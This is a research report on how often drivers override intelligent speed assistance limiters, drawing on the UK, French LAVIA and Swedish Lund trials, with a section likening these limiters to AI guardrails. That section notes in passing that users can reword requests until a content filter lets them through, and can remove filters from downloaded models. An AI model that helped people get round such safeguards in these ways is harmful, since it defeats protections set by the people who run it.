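# How Often Operators Override a Built-in Limiter, and What This Predicts for AI Guardrails

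## What an overridable limiter is and how overriding is counted

Many machines have a safeguard that warns, resists or blocks an operator who is about to break a rule. An overridable limiter blocks the action until the operator deliberately overrides it, for example by pressing a button or pushing a pedal to the floor. The protection it gives depends on how often operators override it, and on whether they do so only in emergencies or out of habit.

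The best field data on overriding comes from cars. Intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which older papers call "intelligent speed adaptation", uses the legal speed limit to inform, warn or restrain the driver. Another large record comes from hospital ordering software, which warns doctors about risky prescriptions. AI products now have comparable layers, usually called guardrails, but the evidence on them is more recent.

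### How the car finds the limit and holds it

An ISA system can use a satellite receiver to locate the car on a map that lists the speed limit for each stretch of road. It can also read speed limit signs with a camera. Some cars combine the two methods, according to *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body.

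Both methods make mistakes. Snow or leaves can hide a sign from the camera. Satellite positioning can place the car on the wrong road. In *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings*, Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024) had to correct records that gave vehicles on a fast arterial the lower limit of the service road beside it. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for ISA in new cars, requires the correct limit over at least 90% of the distance in a road test, so a system could pass while being wrong for a tenth of the route. When the system's limit is too low, the driver gets a false alarm, meaning a warning or block when he was doing nothing wrong. The log still counts an override if he overrides it.

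In the 20 Skoda estates used in the UK trials, the limiter held the car at the speed limit by intercepting the accelerator signal (Lai, Chorlton and Carsten, 2007, *Overall Field Trial Results*). Engineers routed the pedal's electronic signal to the engine through an ISA computer. Well below the limit, the computer passed the signal on unchanged. Within 10% of the limit, it calculated the throttle needed to hold the car at the limit and passed on either that or the driver's input, whichever was smaller, so pressing harder did not make the car go faster. If the car still went more than 2% over the limit, the system applied the brake.

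The speed limiters in New York City's municipal fleet stop a vehicle from accelerating past a set threshold but don't apply the brakes, so a vehicle rolling downhill can still exceed the threshold. For most miles of the pilot, the threshold was 10 or 11 mph above the posted limit. A driver could speed all day without reaching it, and a count of overrides would not include that speeding.

### Four strengths of layer

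An advisory system only informs or warns, like the chime that sounds until a passenger fastens the seat belt. A haptic system acts through touch, like a steering wheel that vibrates when a car drifts across a lane marking. The ISA version is an accelerator pedal that vibrates or pushes back above the speed limit. An overridable limiter blocks an action until the operator insists, like a web browser that blocks a suspicious site until the user clicks through a warning. A non-overridable limiter offers no permitted way past. Truck fleets have long used one, the speed governor, which caps top speed at a fixed figure. The cap doesn't change with the local speed limit, so, as Yahoodik and colleagues point out, a governor set to 65 mph does nothing to slow a truck doing 65 on a 25 mph street.

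A haptic pedal and an overridable limiter are easy to confuse because a driver can get past either by pressing harder, and the European Road Safety Charter's *Intelligent speed assistance (ISA) set to become mandatory across Europe* uses the word "override" for both. The difference is that a haptic pedal takes a little more effort to press but the engine responds to it throughout, whereas a limiter stops the engine from responding to the pedal until the driver makes the extra move.

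Published labels also vary. *Executive Summary of Project Results* (Carsten, Fowkes and colleagues, 2008) divides ISA into advisory, voluntary (meaning an overridable limiter) and mandatory. Yahoodik and colleagues call systems that only warn "passive" and systems that restrain "active". Their active category includes New York's limiter, which has an override button.

Speed limiters can be overridden for two reasons. One is that speeding occasionally looks like the safest course, for instance to finish overtaking. The other is that drivers may be more willing to accept a limiter they can override. Day, Norman and colleagues (2023), in *The adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance by private motorists*, interviewed 40 British drivers, half of whom had a car with a limiter. Most found the technology acceptable so long as they could override it and turn it off.

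### Override, deactivation and defaults

An override gets past the limiter on one occasion while leaving it switched on, whereas deactivation switches it off for a trip, for a session or permanently.

The UK test cars had separate controls for overriding the limiter and switching it off. Drivers could override it by pressing a red button on the steering wheel or pushing a pedal to the floor, and it came back on automatically once the car dropped below the limit. An "Emergency Disable" button on the dashboard removed speed control until the driver switched off the ignition, and the researchers reserved it for system failures. New York's drivers have a button that lifts the restraint for 15 seconds, but they have no off switch. European rules give the driver both an override and an off switch, and the system comes back on the next time the car starts.

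Anyone counting overrides has to know which of these designs produced the log, because a driver who has deactivated the limiter cannot override it. If every driver in a fleet switched the system off at the start of each trip, the fleet's override rate would be zero. To avoid this problem, the European Commission asks carmakers to report both how much driving takes place with the system on or off and how much takes place with the limit observed or overridden. Some actions could still be counted as either deactivation or override. For example, the regulation treats using a button to mute a single warning as partial deactivation, but by the definitions above it is an override, since the next warning will sound as usual.

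Defaults matter too. Under an opt-out default the layer is on unless the operator turns it off; under an opt-in default it stays off until the operator turns it on. A car may also keep its last setting, in which case an owner who dislikes the system has to act only once, or it may reset at each start, in which case he has to act on every trip. (Lai and colleagues call each override an "opt-out", which has nothing to do with defaults.)

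### Why an override rate needs a base

An override rate is the number or extent of overrides divided by distance driven, warnings given, or chances to break the rule. The choice of denominator can reverse a comparison. In an invented example, a log covers two drivers with the same limiter, which beeps each time it cuts in. One is a commuter who drives mostly on motorways, and the other is a courier in a crowded city.

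| | Commuter | Courier |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven | 2,000 miles | 500 miles |
| Warnings (times the limiter cut in) | 80 | 150 |
| Override presses | 20 | 30 |
| Distance covered under override | 300 miles | 15 miles |
| **Share of distance under override** | **15%** | **3%** |
| **Presses per 1,000 miles** | **10** | **60** |
| **Share of warnings overridden** | **25%** | **20%** |

The commuter overrides five times as much as the courier when measured by distance, and slightly more when measured by share of warnings, but the courier overrides six times as much when measured by presses per 1,000 miles. The distance and press figures differ because the commuter presses once and cruises above the limit for 15 miles, while the courier presses to get round a van and is back under the limit half a mile later. Distance is the better measure for someone worried about high-speed crashes,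 and presses are better for studying how often a person decides to override the limiter.

Traffic also complicates the comparison, since a driver stuck in a queue complies whether he wants to or not. Yahoodik and colleagues therefore counted only the time when a vehicle was traveling at 5 mph below the limit or faster, which they call the "opportunity to speed". After they also removed trips outside the city and positioning errors, about 21% of the recorded driving time remained. They measured speeding rather than button presses, but the same base works for overrides. Suppose the commuter had the opportunity to speed on 1,500 of her miles and the courier on 75 of his. Each then overrode on 20% of those miles, so the fivefold gap between them disappears.

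"Share of driving" can mean a share of distance or of time. The UK cars recorded their speed ten times a second, even while waiting at junctions, where speeding was impossible. Lai and colleagues therefore converted the data to one record per five metres travelled. The European rules accept ratios of either time or distance, so two carmakers could report different figures for identical driving. Day and colleagues cite the UK override figure for 70 mph roads as 16% "of the time", but the trial report gives it as a share of distance. The two measures are close on a clear motorway but may differ in a town with many traffic lights.

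### Where the numbers come from

Vehicle logs are the best evidence of what drivers did but poor evidence of why they did it. An override to escape a false alarm looks the same in the log as one to save two minutes. Logs also have gaps, such as roads with no speed limit on the map, which Lai and colleagues excluded. They also require drivers who are willing to have everything recorded. The UK researchers recruited volunteers and turned away anyone with a drink-driving conviction or more than two accidents in three years, which probably removed some of the people a limiter is meant for. Even less data is available for private cars in Europe, because the regulation, with narrow exceptions, forbids ISA systems to store or transmit individual speeding incidents.

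A cheaper method is to look at the settings of parked cars. In *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2025) checked more than 2,000 vehicles brought to dealerships around Washington, DC, for service. Visual speed warnings were on in 71% of vehicles. Among vehicles that also had an audible warning, it was on in 14%. An inspection doesn't rely on owners' memory or honesty, but it detects only deactivation. An owner who leaves the flashing symbol on and ignores it every day counts as a user. That may explain part of the gap between the two figures, since a light is much easier to ignore than a beep. The method also doesn't work for systems that reset at each start, because the inspector would find them on even if the owner turns them off on every drive. Cox and colleagues studied only systems that keep their last setting.

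Interviews can capture patterns of use that inspecting a parked car would miss. Of the 20 limiter owners whom Day and colleagues interviewed, six always drove with it on, 11 used it for particular journeys and three never used it. An inspection would have recorded the 11 as on or off depending on their last trip. But the sample is tiny and came from an online panel, and few people could say how many times they overrode a limiter last month. Opinion surveys are even less direct evidence of behaviour. Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri (2025), in *A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist Technology*, found that 286 California drivers strongly preferred systems they could override, but this doesn't show how often they would override them.

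All three methods can also pick up behavioural adaptation, a change in the operator's behaviour that the layer causes but its designers did not intend. For example, most drivers in the UK trials came to rely on the feel of the throttle instead of reading the speedometer.

### Guardrails in AI products

A guardrail is a layer in an AI product that warns the user about certain outputs or actions, asks the user to confirm them, or blocks them. The weakest guardrails are advisory, such as a reminder to check important facts, shown under a chatbot's answer. Software has no real haptic layer. The closest equivalent is a forced pause before a risky step, which slows the user without stopping them.

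Permission prompts are overridable limiters. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands, editing files or using websites. It uses a permission prompt to ask the user to approve an action, which does not run until the user deliberately approves it. Many agents also have a bypass mode, in which they act without permission prompts. Turning it on is a deactivation, and the prompts that would have followed are not counted.

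Automatic blocking stops an action without asking anyone. It is overridable if the user can approve the action after it is blocked, and non-overridable if the user has no permitted way around the block. Content filters, which check a request or an answer and withhold forbidden material, are usually non-overridable when a company runs the model on its own servers. Users can still try rewording a request until it gets past the filter, which takes no tools and little time. Users who run a downloaded model on their own computers can often remove the filter, which also counts as deactivation.

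Permission prompts for AI agents are only roughly comparable to speed limiters. A speed limiter acts when the car reaches a known speed, whereas permission prompts appear before many actions that break no rule. Approval is often the right answer, so counting every approval as an override would make careful users look reckless. The roles also differ, because a driver takes the car over the limit directly, while an agent proposes an action and the user only consents to it. Agents also have no equivalent of distance driven against which to count overrides. The easiest denominator to obtain is the number of prompts shown, which corresponds to the share of warnings in the table above, but it doesn't account for how much an agent does after a single approval.

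## The UK trials of 2004 to 2006, in which drivers could override the limiter

The most complete record of drivers overriding a speed limiter comes from four trials that the University of Leeds and the engineering firm MIRA ran for the UK's Department for Transport. Drivers covered about 340,000 km of mapped road with the limiter on and overrode it for about 9% of that distance. The share ranged from 1.3% on 60 mph roads to 16.3% on 70 mph roads.

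### Six months in a borrowed car

Each of the four trials lent cars to 20 drivers for six months. Two trials took place in and around Leeds, a large city, and two in Leicestershire, which is mainly rural and small-town. In each area, one trial recruited private motorists through newspaper adverts, and the other recruited fleet drivers, who drove for work and were mostly council employees. Several people withdrew from the last trial for personal reasons, and one replacement drove too little to count. This left 79 drivers, 44 of them men.

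The limiter stayed off for the first 28 days while the car recorded how its driver normally drove. It was then on for 112 days and off again for the last 28, which tested for carry-over, a change in behaviour that persists after the limiter is switched off. The trials had no control group, but the second off period serves much the same purpose. Bad weather or a police campaign might have reduced speeding in the middle months of one trial, but speeding would be much less likely to rise again by coincidence just when the researchers switched the limiter off, in four successive trials.

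The cars covered 570,660 km, including 352,109 km with the limiter on. Lai and colleagues excluded roads without a mapped speed limit, which reduced the limiter-on distance to 339,889 km. They chose to weight drivers by distance in the pooled override figures, so someone who drove 8,000 km counts four times as much as someone who drove 2,000 km.

Besides cutting the throttle and braking lightly, the limiter vibrated the accelerator pedal when drivers asked for at least 40% more throttle than the system would allow, so they could feel that the extra pressure was having no effect. Drivers could override the limiter by pressing the red button or flooring the pedal. When they did, the car beeped and the circle around the speed limit on the dashboard display disappeared. The published override shares combine the two methods.

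After an override, the limiter resumed control when the car dropped below the speed limit, when the driver pressed a green button or, as Carsten and colleagues add, when the car entered a zone with a different limit. One press could therefore last an hour on an empty motorway but only until the next junction in a town, so overriding looks more common on motorways when measured by distance than when measured by number of presses.

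### Where drivers overrode

| Speed limit | Distance with limiter on | Share of that distance overridden | Share of distance over the limit in the first month (limiter off) | Overridden share divided by first-month speeding share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 999 km | 13.3% | 43.2% | 0.31 |
| 30 mph | 124,751 km | 8.1% | 39.5% | 0.21 |
| 40 mph | 51,268 km | 7.7% | 28.4% | 0.27 |
| 50 mph | 19,878 km | 7.0% | 27.8% | 0.25 |
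| 60 mph | 48,987 km | 1.3% | 6.8% | 0.19 |
| 70 mph | 94,006 km | 16.3% | 31.3% | 0.52 |

Roads with a 70 mph limit, mostly motorways, made up 28% of the driving and nearly half of the overridden distance. Lai and colleagues suggest that drivers thought speeding was acceptable there but not in towns. The reset rule probably also contributed to the high share of overriding on these roads. Drivers also said they felt at greater risk with the limiter when overtaking or in fast-moving traffic, so some may have overridden it to keep up with the cars around them.

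The figure for 60 mph roads is very low because drivers seldom exceeded 60 there even without the limiter, so it doesn't show that they liked the limiter better on those roads. In Britain 60 mph is generally the limit on rural single-carriageway roads, where bends and slower vehicles keep most drivers below it. In the first month, when there was no limiter, drivers exceeded 60 on only 6.8% of the distance.

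The last column of the table adjusts for this by dividing the share of distance on which drivers overrode the limiter by the share on which they had been speeding before, a rough proxy for their chances to speed. By this ratio, the 60 mph roads are similar to the 30 mph roads. The 70 mph roads stand out even more than before the adjustment, with a ratio of about a half, compared with a fifth to a third on other roads. The ratio is only approximate because the first-month speeding figures are averages across drivers, while the override figures pool all the kilometres driven.

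The 13.3% figure for 20 mph roads is weak evidence. Only about half of the drivers ever entered a 20 mph zone, and together they drove less than 1,000 km there with the limiter on, so a few people's habits could have produced the whole figure. The 8% figure for 30 and 40 mph roads is much more reliable. It worried Lai and colleagues because drivers are likely to meet pedestrians and cyclists on those roads.

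### Why speeding on 30 mph roads barely fell

Overriding was fairly rare on 30 mph roads, yet speeding there fell only slightly. Drivers exceeded the limit for 39.5% of the distance before the limiter was switched on, and for 35.0% with it on, although it was meant to hold the car at 30.

The table gives this measure for all three periods, along with the 85th percentile speed, which drivers stayed below for 85% of the distance.

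| Speed limit | Distance over the limit: before | Limiter on | After | 85th percentile speed: before | Limiter on | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 43.2% | 42.4% | 46.8% | 25.1 mph | 23.4 mph | 25.2 mph |
| 30 mph | 39.5% | 35.0% | 39.0% | 34.7 mph | 32.2 mph | 34.8 mph |
| 40 mph | 28.4% | 23.9% | 28.5% | 43.4 mph | 41.4 mph | 43.5 mph |
| 50 mph | 27.8% | 24.1% | 28.7% | 52.8 mph | 51.0 mph | 53.0 mph |
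| 60 mph | 6.8% | 5.7% | 7.6% | 56.3 mph | 55.7 mph | 56.0 mph |
| 70 mph | 31.3% | 24.5% | 33.0% | 78.0 mph | 73.7 mph | 76.9 mph |

Most of the speeding that remained on 30 mph roads happened while the limiter was engaged. Drivers overrode it for 8.1% of the distance there, so even if they were speeding for all of that distance, overriding would account for about 8 of the 35 percentage points of speeding, leaving roughly 27.

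The share of driving just above the limit went up mainly because of the limiter's own design. The engineers gave the throttle cut-off some tolerance so that a car climbing a hill could still reach the limit, but this also let cars drift over it on the flat or going downhill. Carsten and colleagues also mention a lag in the system's response, and the short period after a car enters a lower limit while it is still slowing down. Drivers added to the effect because most relied on the feel of the throttle, so they normally cruised at the limiter's cut-off speed, which was slightly above the limit.

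Distance driven over the limit is a poor measure of the limiter's effect because it counts driving at 31 mph in a 30 mph zone the same as driving at 45. The limiter reduced the highest speeds most. On 30 mph roads the 85th percentile fell by 2.5 mph while the mean speed fell by only 0.7 mph, and on 70 mph roads the 85th percentile fell by more than 4 mph. Driving well below the limit hardly changed. Lai and Carsten (2012), in *What benefit does Intelligent Speed Adaptation ISA deliver*, describe the spread of speeds as changing from the usual bell shape to a lopsided one, bunched towards the high end. These results include the stretches where drivers overrode the limiter, so it reduced the fastest driving even though anyone could bypass it by pressing a button.

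Deliberate overriding may explain more of the speeding on motorways than in towns. With the limiter on, drivers were over the limit for 24.5% of the distance on 70 mph roads, and they overrode it for 16.3%. Up to two-thirds of the remaining speeding there could therefore have been deliberate, compared with at most a quarter on 30 mph roads. Most of the speeding in towns occurred because the limiter let cars creep over the limit, though someone with only the speed records might conclude that drivers were defeating it mainly there. Engineers could fix the creep by tightening the cut-off, but that would not stop drivers from overriding the limiter on motorways, and it might give more of them a reason to do so.

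### Who overrode most

Before handing over the cars, the researchers asked drivers how strongly they intended to break the speed limit. They then split the drivers at the median into two groups, one with a stronger intention to speed and one with a weaker intention. The table compares these two groups and three other pairs. The figures for all roads are averages of the published shares, weighted by the distance each group drove under each limit.

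| Drivers | Distance overridden, all roads | 30 mph roads | 70 mph roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 11.2% | 9.3% | 18.3% |
| Women | 6.8% | 6.6% | 12.9% |
| Under 40 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 20.5% |
| 40 and over | 7.5% | 6.6% | 13.4% |
| Stronger intention to speed | 10.5% | 7.8% | 20.1% |
| Weaker intention to speed | 8.1% | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Private motorists | 9.4% | 10.6% | 13.8% |
| Fleet drivers | 9.1% | 5.5% | 19.6% |

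Lai and colleagues conclude that the people who most need the limiter tend to use it least. The differences by age and sex support this. Younger drivers and men exceeded the speed limit more than older drivers and women did, and they also overrode the limiter more on every type of road except 20 mph zones, where there was little data.

Drivers' stated intentions only partly matched how often they overrode the limiter. Those who had said they intended to speed overrode it much more than other drivers on 70 mph roads and somewhat more on 50 mph roads, but slightly less on 30 and 40 mph roads. Lai and colleagues describe them as overriding selectively, which seems a fair reading.

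The drivers who used the limiter least did not necessarily benefit least from it. The statistical tests suggest that it reduced speeding more among younger drivers than older ones, and cut men's speeds more than women's, even though the younger drivers and the men overrode it more. It worked about equally well for both intention groups. People who speed a lot have more speeding to cut, so a driver who used to exceed the limit constantly and now overrides for a fifth of the distance may have changed more than one who seldom sped and never overrides. The "need it most, use it least" finding is a good reason to discourage overriding among these drivers, but not to think the limiter is wasted on them.

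In the table, fleet and private drivers have almost the same overall override rate, but private motorists overrode about twice as much on 30 mph roads and fleet drivers overrode more on 70 mph roads. Lai and colleagues suggest that fleet drivers had accepted the need to obey limits in towns but felt little guilt about speeding on fast roads, though this is a guess. The two groups also made different kinds of journeys. Each had only about 40 people, and the distances they drove were pooled, so a few high-mileage motorway drivers could account for much of the difference.

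*Would those who need ISA, use it?* reports on a separate set of studies, in which drivers who admitted to enjoying speeding also used the limiter less. Drivers in those studies engaged a voluntary system for about half of their driving time, while in the UK trials the limiter was in control for about 91% of the distance. Defaults may partly explain the difference, since the UK trial cars started every trip with the limiter on. The first figure is also a share of time and the second a share of distance, so the two are not directly comparable.

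The logs don't record why drivers overrode the limiter. In *Understanding intentions to override Intelligent Speed Assistance prior to widespread availability*, Rowe, Maurice-Smith and colleagues (2020) asked 121 drivers about their attitudes to overriding, which strongly predicted whether they intended to do it. Some of the beliefs behind those attitudes concerned saving time and enjoying fast driving, while others concerned controlling the car responsibly to avoid a crash. Some people who override may therefore think they are being careful. But intentions only weakly predict what people do on the road. In the UK trials, drivers' stated intention to speed explained only 11% of the variation in how much they sped.

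### Overriding rose with distance driven

Lai and colleagues counted overrides in successive 500 km blocks because an average over four months would hide any change in how often drivers overrode the limiter. They used distance rather than weeks because some people drove several times as far in one week as in the next.

Across all drivers, the number of overrides per block rose until about 2,500 km, then seemed to level off and fall. The levelling off may not be real. All 79 drivers contributed to the first 1,000 km, but after that the low-mileage drivers began to reach the end of their four-month trials. If, for example, the drivers who overrode most often covered only 3,000 km, the average would drop after that distance even if nobody had changed their behaviour.

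To get round this, Lai and colleagues grouped people by the total distance they drove with the limiter on, so that each group contained the same drivers throughout. Overriding rose with experience in these groups too, though more slowly among the 13 people who drove between 5,000 and 6,000 km. The researchers found no common distance at which it stopped rising. The main groups were small, with 9 to 18 drivers each. The counts also mix all types of road, because splitting them by speed limit left too few drivers to compare.

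The overall figure of 9% averages an early period when drivers overrode less often with a later one when they overrode more often. Someone who owned such a car for years might well settle at a higher rate, but four months of data can't establish how much higher. The logs also don't show why the rate rose. Drivers may have learned where the limiter was a nuisance, lost patience with it, or got used to the button. The questionnaires slightly support the last explanation, because after four months drivers felt significantly more in control of disengaging the system than they had before the trial.

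### Speeding returned when the limiter went off

In the last month, with the limiter off again, drivers went back to their old speeds. On 30 mph roads they exceeded the limit for 39.0% of the distance, compared with 39.5% in the first month. There were no statistically significant differences between the first and last months in the distance driven over the limit. Carsten and colleagues see some signs that drivers avoided very high speeds on 70 mph roads. The 85th percentile speed there was 76.9 mph, about 1 mph lower than at the start, but this difference wasn't significant either. Some of the four trials individually showed a carry-over effect, but it disappeared when the researchers pooled the data.

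In the questionnaires, drivers' intention to speed was lower at the end of the trial than at the beginning, and lowest after the final month without the limiter. They also reported fewer lapses, errors and deliberate violations as the trial went on, and fewer still after the limiter was off. Yet their cars recorded about as much speeding in that final month as before the trial, and the logs are better evidence of behaviour than the questionnaires. Perhaps drivers meant to slow down and didn't, or perhaps six months of dealing with road safety researchers had taught them which answers the researchers would approve of.

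After four months with the limiter, drivers were less inclined to think that speeding would get them to their destination sooner, but more inclined to think that it would make them feel good.

Drivers generally came to like the system. Their satisfaction dipped at first, then rose, and was highest once they no longer had the limiter, although drivers who intended to speed were less satisfied than the rest. About 54% said they would have a limiter in their own car if using it were voluntary, and on average they would pay £111 for one. Slightly more (56%) approved of making every driver use one. Some people may accept a limiter only if everyone else has one too, which could explain the higher figure, but the percentages alone don't show that.

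### How far the sample can be trusted

The researchers turned away volunteers with poor driving records and wanted people who drove more than 10,000 miles a year, mostly within the mapped area. Fleet drivers were hard to recruit. In Leeds, the researchers planned to use a single council department, but so few of its staff were interested that they had to look in other departments. People who agree to spend four months with a speed limiter probably mind it less than people who refuse, so drivers in general would probably override it more.

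The drivers also knew that the car recorded every trip, and two researchers accompanied each of them on four observation drives. Being watched may make people behave better, but in the first month, with the recorder running, these drivers still exceeded the limit on almost two-fifths of the distance they drove on 30 mph roads. However, they may have been more reluctant to override the limiter than to speed, because many people drive at 36 in a 30 zone without thinking, while pressing a red button to reject the device under test is a visible choice.

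The trial cars had no off switch for everyday use, which would have raised the override rate. A driver who would have permanently turned off the limiter in his own car could only override it repeatedly in the trial.

### A truck driver who disliked the limiter and seldom overrode it

Lai, Chorlton and colleagues (2007) report in *Results of Truck Trial* that the project also fitted a limiter to a 7.5-tonne delivery truck. They had hoped for several drivers, but the logistics company assigned one person to each route, so one 35-year-old man drove the truck around the villages between Leicester and Hinckley. The limiter was off for two weeks, on for six, then off for one. He could override it in the same two ways as the car drivers.

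The truck driver was hostile to the idea from the start and grew more so. On a scale from 0 to 100, he rated his trust in the system at 55 before using it, 13 after six weeks of use and 5 after a week back in normal driving. He thought it made driving more stressful and less safe, and he wouldn't have wanted one in his truck even if using it were voluntary.

Yet he hardly ever overrode it. He never did so on 40 mph roads and only once on 50 mph roads. Most of his overrides came on 30 mph roads, where they covered less than 0.5% of the distance, or under 6 km out of 1,152. Lai and colleagues think he had few chances to override on the 50 mph roads because most were rural single carriageways, where bends and traffic kept his speed down.

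His record shows the risk of predicting override rates from opinions, since a survey would have classed him as a heavy overrider. As the researchers acknowledge, it is weak evidence about truck drivers in general. He drove a fixed route, the limiter didn't disrupt the delivery schedule, and he was the only subject in a trial that his employer had agreed to. Any of these could have made him less likely to override the limiter. The evidence on carry-over is also unclear. Lai and colleagues call the effect on 30 mph roads prominent in one passage and minimal in another, and they had only a week of driving to judge by.

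## Trials that compared warnings, pedal resistance and limiters

All the cars in the UK trials had the same overridable limiter, so those trials can't show whether a weaker system would have worked as well or a stronger one would have worked better. Researchers elsewhere compared several systems, sometimes with the same drivers. They found that a pedal that pushes back and an overridable limiter each reduced speeding more than a warning did. Removing a limiter's off switch made no clear difference.

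### Three modes in the same French cars

The French transport ministry and the carmakers Renault and PSA Peugeot Citroën paid for the most direct comparison, called LAVIA, a French acronym for a limiter that adapts to the permitted speed. From November 2004 to January 2006, 92 volunteers who lived or worked west of Paris took turns driving 20 cars, each keeping one for eight weeks. For the first two weeks, the car only recorded their driving. They then spent two weeks in each of three modes, always in the same order. *Carnet de route du LAVIA* sets out the first results, which the researchers presented in November 2006.

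In the first mode, which was advisory, the dashboard showed the speed limit and flashed it when the car went over. The second was an overridable limiter with an on/off button. At the speed limit, the accelerator stopped having any effect unless the driver pushed it past a stiff point (a kick-down). The limiter came back on when the car dropped below the limit. The third mode was the same limiter without the button. The researchers called it compulsory, but drivers could still override it with a kick-down. None of the modes used the brakes, so a car could still drift over the limit.

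| | Flashing display | Limiter with off switch | "Compulsory" limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in share of time above the limit | 1.7 points | about 4 points | about 4 points |
| Fall in average excess while above the limit | 0.8 km/h | 2 km/h | 1.4 km/h |
| Share of time switched off | – | 6.8% | no switch |
| Kick-downs per hour | – | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| Share of time in kick-down | – | 3.9% | 5.3% |
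| Drivers who would certainly accept it in their own car | 70% | 45% | 38% |

The limiter cut the time spent above the speed limit by more than twice as much as the flashing display did. The display had no effect on roads with a 50 km/h (31 mph) limit, where drivers spent over half their time. It worked on 90 km/h roads, but less well than the limiter.

Everyone used the modes in the same order, so some of the gap between display and limiter could be due to the passing of time. Probably little of it is, because in other trials the effect of a layer shrank over the weeks, which would have made the last modes look less effective.

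Removing the off switch seems to have had little effect on speeding. Drivers spent about the same amount of time above the limit, even though the time they were free of the limiter fell from nearly 11%, counting both switch-offs and kick-downs, to 5.3%. If drivers had mainly used the switch to speed, they should have replaced it with kick-downs once it was gone, but time in kick-down rose by only 1.4 percentage points. Even that rise may have had nothing to do with the switch, because drivers who had hardly used it also spent more time in kick-down as the weeks passed, going from 4.2% in their first week with the limiter to 6.1% in their fourth. However, the speeding figures cover only periods when the system was running. If that excludes driving with the limiter switched off, they understate speeding in the mode that had a switch.

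Drivers varied widely around these averages. Nearly half had the limiter off for less than 1% of the time, and 5% had it off for more than 30%. Time in kick-down ranged from zero to 29%, and fewer than 15% of drivers used the kick-down freely in both limiter modes.

Overrides and deactivations are also hard to separate in the logs, because drivers were using the off switch as an override button. In 53% of deactivations, the driver switched the limiter back on during the same trip, after a median of 32 seconds, compared with a median of 16 seconds for a kick-down.

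A test before the main trial suggests some reasons why people override a limiter. Twelve other drivers took a car with the "compulsory" limiter round a 72 km route with two observers on board. Each driver used the kick-down between zero and 35 times, commonly on slip roads, on hills, when overtaking and when another car was pressing from behind. They also overrode the limiter where they thought the speed limit was wrong for the road, such as on a dual carriageway with a 50 km/h limit. In the main trial's practice sessions, drivers used the kick-down every time on one slip road with a 70 km/h limit that led onto a road with a 110 km/h limit. A few kick-downs happened only because the driver wanted to see if it worked.

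Drivers liked the advisory display best, although it was the least effective of the three modes. They also trusted it most. All three modes used the same map, but 75% of drivers thought the advisory display always showed the right limit, compared with 60% for the limiter with a switch and 48% for the one without. Drivers can ignore a wrong figure on a display, but a limiter acting on the same figure holds the car back, so they notice more of the errors.

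*Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA) Interface Study* (2020), a briefing from the European Transport Safety Council, reports a University of Leeds study in which drivers ranked the layers the opposite way. They found speed control the most acceptable, followed by a resisting pedal, and found beeps and a vibrating pedal annoying. The kind of warning may explain the disagreement, since LAVIA's display flashed silently.

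### A pedal that pushes back

Haptic ISA, which makes the accelerator pedal resist, falls between a warning and a limiter. Hjälmdahl's *Who needs ISA anyway?* describes the version that Lund University tested in Lund, Sweden. Drivers had to press three to five times harder than normal to push past the resistance, which Hjälmdahl says made it impossible to speed by accident. He classes the pedal as advisory because a determined driver could still go as fast as they liked.

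*Behavioural effects of ISA in different driver categories* (Varhelyi, Adell and Hjälmdahl, 2005) compared pedal resistance with a warning beep. The pedal reduced speeds more than the beep did, and the highest speeds fell most. All 40 drivers, 20 in Hungary and 20 in Spain, tried both, so differences between drivers can't explain the pedal's larger effect.

The Lund trial was much larger but tested only the pedal. It was one of four trials that the Swedish Road Administration ran in different cities between 1999 and 2002. Hjälmdahl (2005), in *In-vehicle speed adaptation*, counts about 4,500 vehicles with systems that only informed the driver, 300 with a resisting pedal, and 300 in a trial that used both approaches. Comparing results between cities mixes the effect of the type of system with the effect of the city.

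In Lund, 284 vehicles, most of them owned by private motorists, had the pedal for 5 to 11 months. It came on automatically inside the city, where drivers could not switch it off. *Speed Regulation by In-Car Active Accelerator Pedal* (Hjälmdahl, Almqvist and Várhelyi, 2002) reports speeds measured midway between junctions on 69 stretches of road. The last column below covers the final month of each driver's trial.

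| Road and speed limit | Mean speed before | First month with pedal | Last month with pedal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arterial, dual carriageway, 70 km/h | 76.0 | 69.0 | 71.1 |
| Arterial, dual carriageway, 50 km/h | 55.3 | 49.9 | 50.3 |
| Arterial, single carriageway, 50 km/h | 52.8 | 48.2 | 49.1 |
| Main street, 50 km/h | 45.2 | 43.7 | 43.2 |
| Main street with many pedestrians and cyclists, 50 km/h | 38.1 | 37.0 | 37.1 |
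| Central street, 30 km/h | 28.7 | 26.3 | 27.0 |

The pedal reduced speeds on arterial roads, where people had been driving above the limit. On busy streets, traffic already kept them below it, so the pedal seldom engaged. Some slower drivers sped up a little on the arterials, perhaps because they accelerated until they felt the resistance and then used the pedal to hold their speed. Várhelyi, Hjälmdahl and colleagues (2002) reported in *The effects of Large Scale use of active accelerator pedal in urban areas* that other traffic in Lund did not slow down over the same period, so the pedal appears to have caused the reduction. Journeys took no longer, although the drivers believed they did.

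At the spots that Hjälmdahl, Almqvist and Várhelyi analysed on 50 km/h arterials, the 85th percentile speed fell by 4 km/h. This equals the 2.5 mph fall on 30 mph roads in the UK trials, where drivers had a limiter. The match doesn't establish that pedal resistance works as well as a limiter, because the Swedish figure comes from selected points on free-flowing roads, where drivers could easily speed, while the British figure covers all driving on 30 mph roads, including in queues and at junctions.

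### Why nobody counted the presses

The Lund reports give no override rate, and one would have been hard to produce. Presses of a button like the one on New York's limiter are easy to count, but a driver overrides a resisting pedal by pushing it harder. The force varies continuously, so researchers would have to decide how much force, and for how long, counts as an override. One long press on a ring road might count once, while a nervous driver who repeatedly pushes and eases off might be counted 20 times.

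Many of the Lund drivers made the problem worse by resting a foot on the resistance fairly often. A driver who does this with the car at exactly the limit is complying, but pressing slightly harder is an override. Speed doesn't reliably distinguish the two, since a car can go over the limit without any extra push. LAVIA's kick-down is easier to count because the pedal has one definite stiff point, with no intermediate response from the limiter.

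The remaining evidence is self-reported. Drivers told Várhelyi and colleagues that they sometimes pressed through the pedal's resistance, and did so significantly more often towards the end of the trial. Younger drivers and those who had disliked the idea from the start reported doing it more.
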